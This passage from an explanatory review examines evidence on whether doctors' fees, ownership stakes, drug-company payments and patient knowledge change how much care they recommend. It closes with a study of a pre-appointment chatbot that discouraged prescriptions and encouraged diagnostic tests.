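Rice reached the opposite conclusion from Clemens and Gottlieb, although both studies examined almost the same kind of event, a redrawing of Medicare's payment areas. The small size of the 1997 changes does not explain the disagreement, because in the standard model the income and substitution effects shrink together. The studies differed more in their methods. Clemens and Gottlieb had thirteen years of data from most of the country, while Rice had a few years from one state, so their estimate deserves more weight as a guide to the effects of a general change in fees. Their long-run estimate is still imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a very slight fall in care after a fee rise to an increase more than three times as large as the rise.

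Yip's result is harder to dismiss, but it need not conflict with theirs. A bypass surgeon loses a lot of income when the fee for their main operation is cut sharply, and has few other services to bill for. Most doctors can shift to other work, and over several years they can also decide whether to buy equipment that a higher fee would pay for. *Physician Induced Demand and Financial Incentives* found both kinds of response among the same doctors after another large fee reform. They provided more of the services that had become better paid, and they added consultations, especially after losing a lot of revenue. The added volume accounted for most of the change in total costs.

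The best estimate is that doctors provide more services when Medicare fees rise generally and fewer when they fall. Large losses concentrated on one specialty can have the opposite effect. US budget forecasters have assumed for years that doctors make up 30% to 50% of any fee cut by providing more services, but that assumption now looks doubtful as a general rule.

### Chemotherapy

American oncologists buy many of the drugs they give patients and bill the insurer for them, so they earn a margin on each dose. Medicare cut its payments for these drugs in 2005. Johnson reports that Jacobson and colleagues found that oncologists then gave more chemotherapy and moved toward drugs whose payments had fallen less. The lost income seems to have led them to treat more, and the relative margins affected which drug they chose.

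*Physician agency and patient survival* analysed a Medicare fee change that increased chemotherapy and found that the extra treatment extended the median life expectancy of lung cancer patients by about 18%. For a group with a median of ten months to live, that would be almost two months more. The additional patients were therefore not having a harsh treatment only for the sake of their doctors' incomes. Some patients would still reasonably refuse chemotherapy for that gain, because survival is not all they care about.

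According to the paper, there are two possible explanations when a change in doctors' incentives leads to more care. Doctors may be persuading patients to have care that does not help, or they may have stopped withholding care that does. The survival figures favour the second explanation here. The patients who agreed to chemotherapy after the fee change had good reason to, whatever had prompted their doctors to suggest it. The earlier patients who could have benefited, but whose doctors did not recommend it, had more cause for complaint. Consent could not have protected them because they had no proposal to refuse.

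### Fees compared with salaries

A randomised trial can rule out the possibility that doctors who like to do more choose fee-for-service. In *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service*, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin (1987) randomly assigned paediatric residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, to a salary or a fee for each visit. Over nine months, the residents on fees scheduled about 30% more visits per child. Nearly all of the extra visits that took place were check-ups of healthy children. The residents on fees missed fewer of the check-ups recommended by the American Academy of Pediatrics, but they also scheduled more check-ups that its guidelines did not call for. Paying per visit therefore corrected some undertreatment and caused some overtreatment. The trial was small, and residents at a teaching clinic may behave differently from doctors who run a practice.

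*How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which medical students played doctors and chose how many services to give to a series of imaginary patients. Each choice earned the student money and produced a benefit for the patient, which the experimenters converted into a donation to treat real people with cataracts. The students could see which quantity would benefit each patient most, a benchmark that studies of real doctors lack.

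Students on fee-for-service gave more care than was best for the patient, and students on capitation gave less. Both groups gave up some earnings to help the patient. Patients who needed a lot of care did better under fee-for-service, and those who needed little did better under capitation. The experiment shows that people will knowingly trade some of a patient's benefit for their own income, at least when the stakes are modest and they never meet the patient. It cannot show whether the students would also have talked patients into accepting too much or too little care, because the patients had no say.

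A 2006 Dutch reform gives better evidence about what doctors propose. General practitioners had received capitation for socially insured patients and a fee per service for privately insured ones. The reform replaced both with a mixture of the two, so doctors began to earn a fee for additional contacts with socially insured patients. *Moral hazard and supplier-induced demand* (van Dijk, van den Berg and colleagues, 2013) used records from 32 practices and about 35,000 people, which distinguished contacts requested by patients from those initiated by doctors. Contacts initiated by doctors rose more among the socially insured than among the privately insured, most clearly at ages 25 to 54.

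The socially insured paid nothing for visits before or after the reform, so their own costs cannot explain the change. The comparison may overstate what a new fee does, because the reward for seeing privately insured patients probably fell at the same time. The records also do not show whether the new appointments were useful, and a doctor on capitation has a reason to skip a follow-up visit that the patient needs.

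The US military allows another comparison because its members and their families may get care from either salaried doctors at military hospitals or civilian doctors paid fee-for-service. Nguyen, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Provider-Induced Demand in the Treatment of Carotid Artery Stenosis*, followed 10,579 people with a narrowed artery in the neck, which can cause a stroke. Doctors can treat the condition with drugs, clear the artery surgically or hold it open with a stent. After adjustment for demographic and clinical differences, the odds of having either procedure were 1.63 times as high under fee-for-service. At that ratio, if 10% of comparable patients had a procedure in the salaried system, about 15% would have one under fee-for-service.

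The ratio was 2.07 among patients with symptoms and 1.53 among those without. Patients with symptoms generally have more to gain from a procedure, so unnecessary operations by civilian surgeons alone do not easily explain the wider gap among them. Military doctors may have done too few procedures. Patients and doctors were also not randomly assigned to the two systems, and medical records omit some of the reasons surgeons operate.

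Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems*, examined more directly whether operations were needed. They counted how many of about 305,000 shoulder, knee, wrist and ankle operations in the same military system were of low value according to published research. One example was removing part of a torn knee cartilage in someone over 40, with no other procedure at the same time. Under fee-for-service, 35% of the operations were of low value, compared with 20% of those by salaried surgeons. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of an operation being of low value were 1.41 times as high under fee-for-service.

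The result varied by operation. Among patients who were not on active duty, the adjusted odds that a rotator cuff repair in the shoulder was of low value were twice as high under fee-for-service as in the salaried system, but for the knee operation they were about half as high. The knee operation made up more than half of all the low-value surgery in the study. Something other than fees, perhaps habit or training, must keep salaried surgeons doing it. The percentages are also shares of operations performed, so a surgeon who operated on twice as many people as a colleague, with the same mix of useful and useless operations, would look no worse.

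*Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk* (Ogundeji, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap in Alberta. It covers nearly 400,000 people who saw a specialist about a possible heart problem but had no known heart disease and few risk factors. Cardiologists on fee-for-service had 73% of these patients tested with heart scans or treadmill tests, while salaried cardiologists had 19% tested. For general internists, the rates were 21% on fee-for-service and 4% on salary.

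Much of the gap between the cardiologists probably reflects differences in their patients and practices. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of testing by a salaried cardiologist were 0.27 times those for one paid by fees. For a patient with a 73% chance of a test, that ratio would lower the chance to about 43%, well above 19%. The researchers also had no record of symptoms, so the fee-for-service cardiologists may have seen more people with chest pain. But the results held when the researchers excluded everyone who received a heart diagnosis within the following year. Doctors' own choice of payment method is also less likely than usual to bias the comparison, since Alberta has few salaried posts and some doctors who wanted one had to work for fees. Some of the fee-for-service doctors could also bill for interpreting the tests or owned part of the facility, so they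 had more at stake than the consultation fee.

Selection is harder to dismiss in the Dutch hospital data. *The effect of physician remuneration on regional variation in hospital treatments* found that an area where 1% more patients saw fee-for-service rather than salaried doctors had about 0.27% more cataract treatments. For varicose veins, doctors in private clinics treated even more patients than hospital doctors paid the same way. The paper suggests that doctors who care more about income may choose private clinics. Such doctors might recommend more treatment than their colleagues however they were paid.

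### Doing too little under capitation

Under capitation, the worry is that doctors won't offer some treatments. Johnson lists several studies in which doctors on capitation spent less time with patients and provided less care to each. Salaried doctors, and doctors whose bonuses depended on limiting the use of services, also tended to provide less care. But in a *JAMA* study, Conrad, Maynard and colleagues found no significant relation between how primary care doctors were paid and how much care their patients used or what it cost. The patients' age and sex and the generosity of their insurance mattered more.

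Less care may still be enough, since fee-for-service patients may have been getting too much. Johnson adds that even a doctor who is a perfect agent for the patient may have to provide less if the health plan rations what is available. Studies that compare care with some standard of need give better evidence of whether patients get too little. In the laboratory experiment, students on capitation gave patients less than they knew to be best. In the trial of paediatric residents, those on salary missed more of the recommended check-ups. A salary resembles capitation in that another visit earns the doctor nothing.

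A parent whose child's doctor never schedules a check-up usually does not know that one was due. Researchers also have trouble seeing omissions, because records of what doctors did are easier to find than records of what they failed to mention. The literature may therefore understate undertreatment, although nobody knows by how much.

### When more care is not disloyal advice

Higher fees can increase care without any doctor misleading a patient. A practice might open on Saturdays or take on people it used to turn away. Alexander and Schnell, in *The Impacts of Physician Payments on Patient Access, Use, and Health*, found that when Medicaid paid more for first visits, fewer patients reported that doctors had turned them away. Patients also made more visits and reported better health, and children missed less school. A researcher who looked only at the number of visits could have mistaken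 the increase for induced demand.

The health effects of the extra care in Clemens and Gottlieb's study are less clear. Among about 800,000 patients with cardiovascular disease, a 1% rise in fees increased care by about 0.9%. The estimated chance of death within four years fell by about 0.06 percentage points, but the margin of error included no effect. Hospital admissions for heart attacks rose slightly. The extra care seemed to prolong the lives of patients aged 65 to 74, but not of those aged 75 and over, who received at least as much of it. Insurance claims also contain no information about pain or mobility, which are the main reasons for much elective surgery.

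Clemens and Gottlieb also found that fees had the largest effect where the medical case for treatment is least clear. Relatively elective services, such as cataract surgery and joint replacement, made up a third of all care but accounted for about two-thirds of the response. Fees hardly affected the use of dialysis and cancer procedures. They attribute this pattern to doctors' concern for their patients. If a treatment helps a few people greatly and harms the rest, a doctor who cares about patients will not give it to more people for a slightly higher fee. But there are always more people for whom the decision is close when a treatment offers a moderate benefit to many. In those close decisions, patients also depend most on how the doctor describes the options.

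*Physicians as Persuaders* (2026) provides evidence of persuasion from Chinese insurance claims in which doctors' payments and patients' share of the bill varied at random. Doctors responded less to a higher fee when their patients paid a larger share of it. A model of persuasion predicts this, because patients with more to lose need stronger reasons to agree. The evidence is not conclusive, because a higher fee also raises the bill for patients who pay a percentage of it, and even fully informed patients would then refuse more often.

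McGuire reviewed the earlier evidence in 2000 and concluded that "doctors can influence quantity and sometimes do so for their own purposes". The Incidental Economist, which quotes this conclusion, also quotes Pauly's view that doctors would rather tell the truth but "would be willing to surrender some accuracy for some amount of money income". Together, the earlier and later studies strongly support the claim that doctors can influence quantity. They support the claim that doctors sometimes do so for their own purposes mainly where doctors made up for lost income, as obstetricians and bypass surgeons did, and where doctors themselves proposed the extra visits, as in the Netherlands. An increase in services after a fee rises is weaker evidence, because it can happen without doctors persuading patients.

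Clemens and Gottlieb also followed about 476,000 Medicare patients with low back pain. Higher fees led to more office visits and physical therapy but had no detectable effect on spinal surgery, which only 2% of the patients had. Clemens and Gottlieb take this as a sign that moderate incentives do not generally lead doctors to expose patients to serious risks for little benefit. However, their estimate for surgery is too imprecise to rule out a response as strong as the one for physical therapy. It also reflects fee changes of a few per cent, whereas a surgeon advising a patient on whether to have an operation earns the whole fee only if she agrees.

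## Does owning the clinic or taking company money change referrals?

A surgeon who owns part of the centre where she operates stands to gain more than her fee if a patient agrees to surgery. Researchers have studied doctors who own surgery centres, scanners and radiation equipment, doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe, and doctors who accept meals from drug companies. In most of these studies, doctors with a stake in a service order more of it. Part of the difference existed before they acquired the stake, and the rest does not always harm patients.

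### What a share adds to the fee

Medicare pays the doctor and the facility separately. For a colonoscopy in 2023, it paid the doctor $199 wherever the procedure took place, and it paid the facility $610 if it was a surgery centre or $1,026 if it was a hospital (Munnich, Richards and colleagues, *Raising the Stakes*).

Suppose a surgery centre keeps $300 of its $610 after paying for the staff time and supplies for one more colonoscopy. A doctor who owns 10% of the centre gains $30 on top of the $199, and a sole owner gains $300. Owners also share the profit on their colleagues' patients. John Hollingsworth of the University of Michigan, quoted in Medical Xpress (2010), adds that a busy centre makes the investment itself more valuable. Munnich and colleagues cite trade press reports of shares costing from $100,000 to more than $500,000, which means many new owners have a loan to repay.

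An ownership share matters even more to a doctor who orders a scan but does not interpret it, because that doctor would otherwise earn nothing from the scan. Most of the payment for a scan covers performing it. For one type of CT scan in 2010, 79% of Medicare's payment was for the machine, supplies and staff, and 21% was for interpreting the images.

Patients can guess that a surgeon charges for surgery, but a surgery centre's bill does not show whether the surgeon owns a share of the centre. Doctors own most American surgery centres, and Munnich and colleagues think patients are unlikely to know about their doctors' investments. US law restricts self-referral but exempts surgery centres and many services that doctors provide in their own offices. Patients in Crawford and Sobel's model allow for the doctor's financial interest when they weigh the advice, but real patients cannot do this if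 they don't know that the doctor owns a share.

### Doctors who own scanners

Early studies compared doctors who had imaging equipment in their offices with doctors who sent patients to a radiologist. Hillman and colleagues first did this in 1990, using insurance claims for about 65,000 episodes of care for four common conditions, including low back pain. *Physicians' utilization and charges for outpatient diagnostic imaging in a Medicare population* (Hillman, Olson and colleagues, 1992) extended the comparison to ten conditions, using 174,800 claims from the health fund of the American mine workers' union. According to Axis Imaging News, doctors with their own equipment used imaging 2.4 to 11.1 times as often in the first study and 1.7 to 7.7 times as often in the second, depending on the condition and the doctor's specialty.

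*Physician Ownership of Physical Therapy Services* (Mitchell and Scott, 1992) compared physical therapy centres in Florida. Patients made 39% to 45% more visits at centres that referring doctors partly owned. Licensed therapists at the other centres spent about 60% more time on each visit, so it is harder to attribute the extra visits to more thorough care.

These gaps may exist partly because doctors who order many scans have the most reason to buy a scanner, and they would order more than their colleagues even without one. A better test is to follow the same doctors before and after they buy, so that lasting differences between doctors don't affect the comparison. Baker (2010), in *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending*, did this with Medicare claims from 1999 to 2005. After orthopaedists began billing for MRI scans, their patients had about 38% more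 scans within thirty days of a first visit. Spending on the patients' other care also rose.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made a similar comparison in *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012). It identified providers, mostly doctors, who began to self-refer in 2009 because they had bought or leased a scanner or joined a practice that had one. Their average MRI referrals rose from 25.1 in 2008 to 42.0 in 2010, while the average for providers who never self-referred fell from 20.6 to 19.2.

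About a fifth of the gap existed before the change. In 2010 the new self-referrers made 22.8 more referrals than those who never self-referred, but they had already made 4.5 more in 2008. The GAO estimated that self-referral led to 400,000 extra scans in 2010, at a cost of $109 million. This is probably too high, because the GAO did not adjust for such earlier differences. It assumed that self-referring providers would otherwise have referred as often as others with the same specialty and practice size.

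A comparison over time can still mislead if doctors buy scanners when they expect to need them. The GAO's averages are per provider, so a provider with a growing practice would refer more patients even if the share referred stayed the same. Owning a scanner also makes scans easier to arrange, which could increase their use without any financial motive. But the GAO cites a finding by Medicare's advisory commission that only 8.4% of brain MRI scans took place on the same day as an office visit, which weakens the convenience explanation.

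One study of this kind, *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* (2015), found no statistically significant effect. It matched 23 orthopaedic practices that had bought a scanner with 23 that had not, and compared each doctor's scans in the year before the purchase with those in the year after. It left out the year of purchase in case the practice was working through a backlog. The difference between the groups was small, but the sample was also small and came from a survey supported by the orthopaedic surgeons' academy, whose members would lose income if Congress banned such scanners. Baker's larger study deserves more weight, but the size of the effect among orthopaedists remains uncertain.

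A patient with a bad back has little reason to refuse a scan, because it is painless and insurance covers most of the cost. But if the scan shows a worn disc, it may become part of the case for surgery.

### Radiation for prostate cancer

Intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) directs shaped beams of radiation at the prostate in about 45 sessions over several weeks. Urologists usually diagnose prostate cancer, and in the 2000s some urology practices bought IMRT equipment. GAO's *Higher Use of Costly Prostate Cancer Treatment by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2013) reports that experts consider three treatments appropriate for low-risk cancers: IMRT, surgical removal of the prostate, and brachytherapy (implanting radioactive sources in the prostate). A course of IMRT cost Medicare about $31,600, compared with about $17,000 for either of the other two.

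Mitchell (2013) compared 35 urology groups that had acquired IMRT with 35 similar groups that had not. At leading cancer centres, where urologists had no ownership stake in IMRT, its use stayed at 8%. The GAO followed providers who began to self-refer in 2008 or 2009. The table shows the changes in both studies and the GAO's MRI figures.

| Measure | New owners or self-referrers | Comparison group |
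|---|---|---|
| MRI referrals per provider, 2008 to 2010 | 25.1 to 42.0 | 20.6 to 19.2 |
| Prostate patients referred for IMRT, GAO | 37.0% to 54.2% | 31.4% to 33.1% |
| Prostate patients treated with IMRT, Mitchell | 13.1% to 32.3% | 14.3% to 15.6% |

The two prostate studies start from very different rates, probably because they selected patients and practices differently, but their estimates of the change are close. Relative to the comparison group, IMRT use rose by 15.5 percentage points in the GAO's data and by 16.4 in Mitchell's after adjustment. Mitchell's funder, the American Society for Radiation Oncology, had an interest in the result because its members compete with urologists' practices for these patients, so the agreement with the GAO's estimate is reassuring.

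Most of the additional IMRT seems to have replaced other treatments. Among men diagnosed in 2009, self-referring providers sent 7% for brachytherapy and 13% for surgery, compared with 14% and 18% for other providers. The two kinds of provider monitored similar shares without treatment (21% and 23%). Among self-referring groups, the growth in IMRT came entirely from practices made up mostly of urologists. IMRT use declined slightly in groups with many specialties, perhaps because each urologist received a smaller share of the profit.

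NEJM Journal Watch notes that Mitchell did not assess whether the treatment was appropriate. For many of these men it probably was, so a urologist could recommend IMRT without saying anything false. Surgery more often causes erectile dysfunction and short-term urinary problems, while IMRT can cause bowel problems. But a man who understood and accepted the risks of IMRT might still have preferred brachytherapy if his urologist had described it with equal enthusiasm. About 15 in every 100 patients of the new self-referrers had a treatment they probably would not have had before the purchase.

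### Surgery centres

A raw comparison in *Why Surgeon Owners of Ambulatory Surgical Centers Do More Surgery Than Non-Owners* (Yee, 2012) found that orthopaedic surgeons in Florida who owned surgery centres did 52% to 111% more surgery than those who did not. Yee's earlier study, *Physicians on board* (2011), suggests that much of such a gap exists before any investment. Florida doctors who joined the boards of surgery centres were already doing more procedures than their colleagues. After adjusting for this, she found that joining a board raised the number of procedures they did by 27%, and the number of colonoscopies by 16%.

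Munnich and colleagues object that board members are a small and changing group of owners, many of whom had invested years earlier. They also note that Yee did not show whether the doctors' volumes had been rising before they joined the board. They used federal ownership records to follow 741 doctors for two and a half years before and after a first investment, alongside about 17,000 doctors who never invested.

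About three-quarters of the new owners had already worked in surgery centres. After investing, they did 16% more Medicare procedures in surgery centres and 10% fewer in hospitals, and their total volume rose by 7%. Medicare still paid 13% less for their patients' procedures, because surgery centres charge less than hospitals. The other new owners mostly moved patients from hospitals to surgery centres. Their total volume showed no clear change, and Medicare's payments for their patients' procedures fell by 37%. Neither group's patients went to an emergency department more often in the month after a procedure.

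To test whether a new centre would attract patients from hospitals whoever owned it, Munnich and colleagues looked at 277 non-investing doctors who worked in the same county and specialty as an owner of a newly opened centre. These doctors did not significantly change where they operated, which suggests that ownership caused most of the shift.

This is the best evidence against treating every ownership stake as a threat to patients. A doctor without a share has no financial reason to care whether a colonoscopy costs a total of $809 or $1,225, though the patient may pay part of the bill. A share in the cheaper facility gives the doctor a reason to choose it. This is weaker evidence that patients needed their procedures, because emergency visits can reveal a botched operation but not an unnecessary one. The 7% increase came with a similar increase in the number of patients, which could mean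 that owners got better operating slots or that they recommended surgery to people they would previously have told to wait. These doctors had also begun doing more procedures in surgery centres six months before they invested, so some of the change may reflect plans they had already made.

### Selling the drug or doing the procedure

In Japan, many doctors dispense the drugs they prescribe and keep the difference between the wholesale price and the price the insurer pays. Johnson cites work by Toshiaki Iizuka showing that their prescriptions respond to this markup. In *Experts' Agency Problems* (2007), Iizuka found that doctors favoured drugs for high blood pressure with larger markups, but responded even more strongly to what the patient would have to pay. In his 2012 study of generic drugs, however, he found that doctors often failed to take patients' costs into account, which helped to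 explain why they seldom prescribed cheaper generics.

Patients rarely have a view on which of two similar blood pressure drugs to take. A patient who accepts the prescription is agreeing to treatment for high blood pressure, and it may not occur to her that the doctor chose between brands that earn different profits.

Some cardiologists only diagnose heart disease, and others can also treat it by opening a narrowed artery with a thin tube. Johnson reports that Afendulis and Kessler (2007) found that patients of cardiologists who do both were more likely to have the procedure. Like the experts Darby and Karni described, these cardiologists sell what they recommend, but money may not be the reason for the difference. Cardiologists who have spent years learning a procedure may have more confidence in it, and other doctors may send them the patients most likely to need it.

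### Meals and payments from drug companies

US law forbids drug companies to pay doctors for prescribing their products, but companies may pay doctors to give talks and may buy lunch for a practice while a sales representative describes a drug. A doctor who has eaten the lunch gains nothing more if a patient accepts the drug, so any effect on prescribing must come from what the doctor learned, from gratitude or from the hope of further invitations.

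*Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) matched company payments with about 280,000 doctors' prescriptions for four brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives. The odds were 1.18 times as high for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and 2.18 times as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who received more meals prescribed more. However, sales representatives prefer to visit doctors who already like their products, and this alone could produce the same pattern.

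Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, dealt with that problem by following each doctor's use of each drug over time. Prescriptions by paid and unpaid doctors followed similar trends before a payment, but in the months afterward the paid doctors prescribed more of the company's drug. They also moved to slightly less effective drugs on average, though the difference was probably too small to affect patients' health. When a drug lost its patent, doctors paid by its maker switched patients to the generic version as quickly as other doctors did.

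Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 academic medical centres that restricted visits and gifts from sales representatives. Compared with similar doctors elsewhere, doctors at these centres reduced the market share of promoted drugs by 1.67 percentage points, from an average of 19.3%. The policies limited both gifts and visits, so the study cannot show which mattered more.

The causal studies confirm that company promotion changes prescribing, but they suggest a smaller effect than the raw comparisons do. Even a small change is worth a great deal to a company across millions of prescriptions. For any one patient, a doctor's share in a radiation machine is probably a bigger reason for caution than a meal paid for by a drug company.

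### When investors own the practice

A doctor can also work for an organisation that has a stake in the patient's decision. Private equity firms use investors' money to buy businesses, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that these firms have been buying surgery centres as more operations move there. It also reports that they generally sell the medical practices they buy to other private equity firms. Hospitals and some insurers buy surgery centres too.

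*Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices With Changes in Health Care Spending and Utilization* (Singh et al., 2022) examined 578 dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology practices that private equity firms had bought, and compared them with similar independent practices. The acquired practices raised their charges by about 20% per claim and saw about 26% more patients. Longer opening hours or better marketing could explain the additional patients.

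In *Outside equity and healthcare firm behavior*, Lin, Munnich and colleagues studied surgery centres before and after private equity deals and a stock market listing. Charges for the same mix of services rose by up to half, but the number of procedures did not change. The new investors seem to have raised prices without getting doctors to operate more. Higher prices can cost patients and insurers a lot of money, but they are a different problem from biased advice about whether to have surgery.

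Hospital employment can restrict a doctor's advice more directly. The Becker's article *Hospitals — not PE — driving physicians toward higher-cost settings* summarises a report that found hospital-employed doctors often have limited ability to send patients to a cheaper facility outside their own system, even when it would be clinically suitable. If a patient asked about personal investments, such a doctor could truthfully say they had none and still not mention the cheaper surgery centre across town.

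## Are patients who know more better protected?

If doctors sell unneeded care by relying on what patients don't know, patients with medical training should receive less of it than other people, and better information should make everyone's consent a stronger safeguard. Johnson explains that a doctor who maximises profit but cannot change what patients want has no reason to treat informed and uninformed patients differently. A difference in treatment between the two groups therefore points to inducement. Informed patients should receive less care than uninformed patients where doctors earn more by doing more, and more care where doctors gain by doing less.

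### Surveys of doctors as patients

The earliest comparisons did not support the theory. Johnson reports that Bunker and Brown (1974) compared surgery among the families of doctors, lawyers, businessmen and ministers in the same county. The doctors' families reported at least as many operations as the others. Bunker and Brown concluded that doctors must want more surgery for reasons the study had not measured. Hay and Leahy (1982) adjusted for income, insurance and self-reported health, and still found that doctors used more care.

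Domenighetti and colleagues (1993) found that the average person in Switzerland was about a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have had one of seven major operations.

The groups in these surveys could not be made fully comparable. Doctors may pay less for care, receive better care or differ in health, and any of these could hide an effect of knowledge or create a false one. Ubel and colleagues (2011) asked doctors about two scenarios involving fatal diseases and found that they wanted less intensive treatment for themselves than they would recommend to patients. Medical knowledge cannot explain that difference, because everyone who answered was a doctor. The doctors may have assumed that patients would value a small chance of survival more than they did.

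### Caesareans among doctors

In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied childbirth, where a patient's own knowledge matters more because a woman in labour has no time to get an independent second opinion. They matched California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors, then compared 3,286 first births to doctors with about 579,000 first births in other families with at least one college-educated parent. They adjusted for the mother's age, race, neighbourhood income and many medical risks.

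In hospitals where a caesarean usually paid more than a vaginal birth, 29.1% of mothers who were not doctors had one. The rate among mothers who were doctors was 2.1 percentage points lower after adjustment. The two groups scheduled caesareans in advance equally often, so the whole difference came from decisions made after labour began, when guidelines are vaguer. The hospitals the two groups chose explained only about a fifth of the difference. In Texas, where some records named the obstetrician, the rate among mothers who were doctors was about 2.5 points lower than among other mothers with the same obstetrician, although this estimate is imprecise.

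Relevant knowledge seemed to matter more than being a doctor. Among Texas mothers, doctors whose specialties had some connection with surgery or childbirth had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-doctors. For doctors in other specialties, the difference was only about 1 point.

Johnson and Rehavi could also test what happens when the incentive is reversed. A health maintenance organisation (HMO), a type of insurer, ran its own hospitals in California and paid nearly all its doctors a salary. These hospitals bore the extra cost of a caesarean, and medical groups that stayed under budget could earn more. The table shows how far adjusted caesarean rates differed, in percentage points, from the rate for non-doctors at other hospitals.

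| Mothers | Other hospitals | HMO-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Non-doctors | 0 (baseline) | −4.9 |
| Doctors | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The hospital's financial incentive changed the caesarean rate by almost 5 percentage points among mothers who weren't doctors, and hardly at all among those who were. If the doctors' rate is roughly right, other mothers had about two caesareans too many per 100 births where caesareans paid well, and three or four too few in the HMO's hospitals. The second figure is less certain because only 520 of the doctors gave birth in the HMO's hospitals.

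Outside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer serious tears and infections than other mothers, and their babies had fewer injuries, so they do not seem to have avoided surgery by taking greater risks. In the HMO's hospitals, other mothers had more severe bleeding after birth, but doctors did not.

Two other explanations for doctors' lower caesarean rate fit the evidence poorly. Self-employed women had about as many caesareans as other educated women, which suggests that doctors don't avoid surgery because time off work is expensive for them. The gap was at least as large in Texas, where the law was more favourable to obstetricians, as in California, which suggests that it doesn't arise because obstetricians worry less about being sued by a colleague. Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out professional courtesy, such as an obstetrician spending more time with a colleague in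 labour.

They also offer a model of how knowledge could protect a patient through consent. An informed patient agrees to a caesarean only if she needs one, while an uninformed patient defers to her obstetrician. The obstetrician cannot be sure which kind of patient she is and dislikes giving bad advice to someone who will recognise it. Let p be the chance that she is informed and π the extra profit from a caesarean. In the simplest version, the obstetrician lowers the level of medical need at which they recommend surgery by

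π × (1 − p) / 2p

If the probability p that the patient is informed is 10%, the threshold falls by 4.5π. If p is 50%, it falls by only 0.5π, and if p is 100%, it doesn't fall. A patient can therefore get better advice just because she might know enough to object, so an uninformed patient could benefit from appearing informed.

### Patients who mention what they know

Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, tested the effect of appearing informed. They sent pairs of trained visitors reporting the same mild cold symptoms to the same doctors in a Chinese city. One visitor in each pair added that, according to the internet, people with simple colds or flu should not take antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to these visitors about 25 percentage points less often. They also prescribed cheaper treatment and explained more about side effects. Differences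 in health or wealth cannot explain this result, because the visitors followed a script.

However, Johnson points out that the doctors may have taken this remark to mean that the patient didn't want antibiotics. A doctor who assumes that patients want antibiotics would stop offering them to someone who seemed not to want them, whether or not that person knew anything about medicine.

*Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2012) describes a second experiment designed to separate the possible motives. At the time, Chinese hospitals could add 15% to the price of the drugs they sold, and doctors' bonuses often depended on revenue. Teams of five students visited each hospital with mild flu-like symptoms that did not call for antibiotics. One student followed the basic script, and each of the others changed it in one of the ways shown below.

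| What the visitor did | Share who received an antibiotic prescription |
|---|---|
| Followed the basic script | 63.3% |
| Gave the doctor a small gift | 50.0% |
| Showed knowledge about antibiotics | 43.3% |
| Said they would buy any drugs elsewhere | 11.7% |
| Showed knowledge and said they would buy elsewhere | 8.3% |

These results make it unlikely that most of the doctors were simply trying to please patients. A doctor who thought a patient wanted antibiotics could still have prescribed them for purchase elsewhere, and a gift should have made the doctor more willing to do so. However, visitors who said they would shop elsewhere might also have seemed distrustful or worried about cost, and doctors gave them noticeably worse service.

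The experiment does not show whether doctors responded to a visitor's knowledge or to the visitor's preference, because the script that displayed knowledge also conveyed that the visitor did not want to take antibiotics unnecessarily. The distinction made no difference to students with mild symptoms, who were better off without the drugs. It could matter a great deal to someone with bacterial pneumonia who had read the same advice about colds. A doctor who took the remark as a sign of knowledge might explain why the advice did not apply, but one who took it as a preference might not prescribe a drug the patient needed.

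Patients who showed knowledge prevented about a third of the unnecessary prescriptions, while removing the financial incentive prevented about four-fifths. Patients' knowledge made little further difference once the incentive was gone. One fact from the internet also protects a patient much less than a medical education does, since a doctor can reply that the illness is not a simple cold.

Information can also change what patients are willing to accept. In an experiment with written scenarios, *Subtle Differences in Physician Communication and Substantial Impacts on Patient Decision‐Making* found that a doctor's explicit recommendation made people more willing to have a CT scan of little value. Information about the scan's benefits and risks dissuaded more than half of them at various points. The researchers wrote that information, but in a real consultation it would usually come from the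 doctor recommending the scan.

### A chatbot before the appointment

Patients can now get medical information from a chatbot before they see a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, a randomly chosen half received a link to a chatbot built on a general-purpose language model. The doctors did not know about the experiment, which covered 11,666 completed visits. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link.

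The chatbot was much more cautious about drugs than about tests. It attached warnings to around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines, and to 70% of its mentions of other drugs. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5% of the time. It also usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned general medication in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot brought it up in 59% of its replies.

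The consultations matched this advice. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change detectably. Most patients ignored the link, so the effect on those who used it must have been much larger. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for these patients, the share of visits with a prescription fell by 27 points and the share with a test rose by 16. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed information patients had found themselves, which suggests that patients were asking for tests and questioning drugs.

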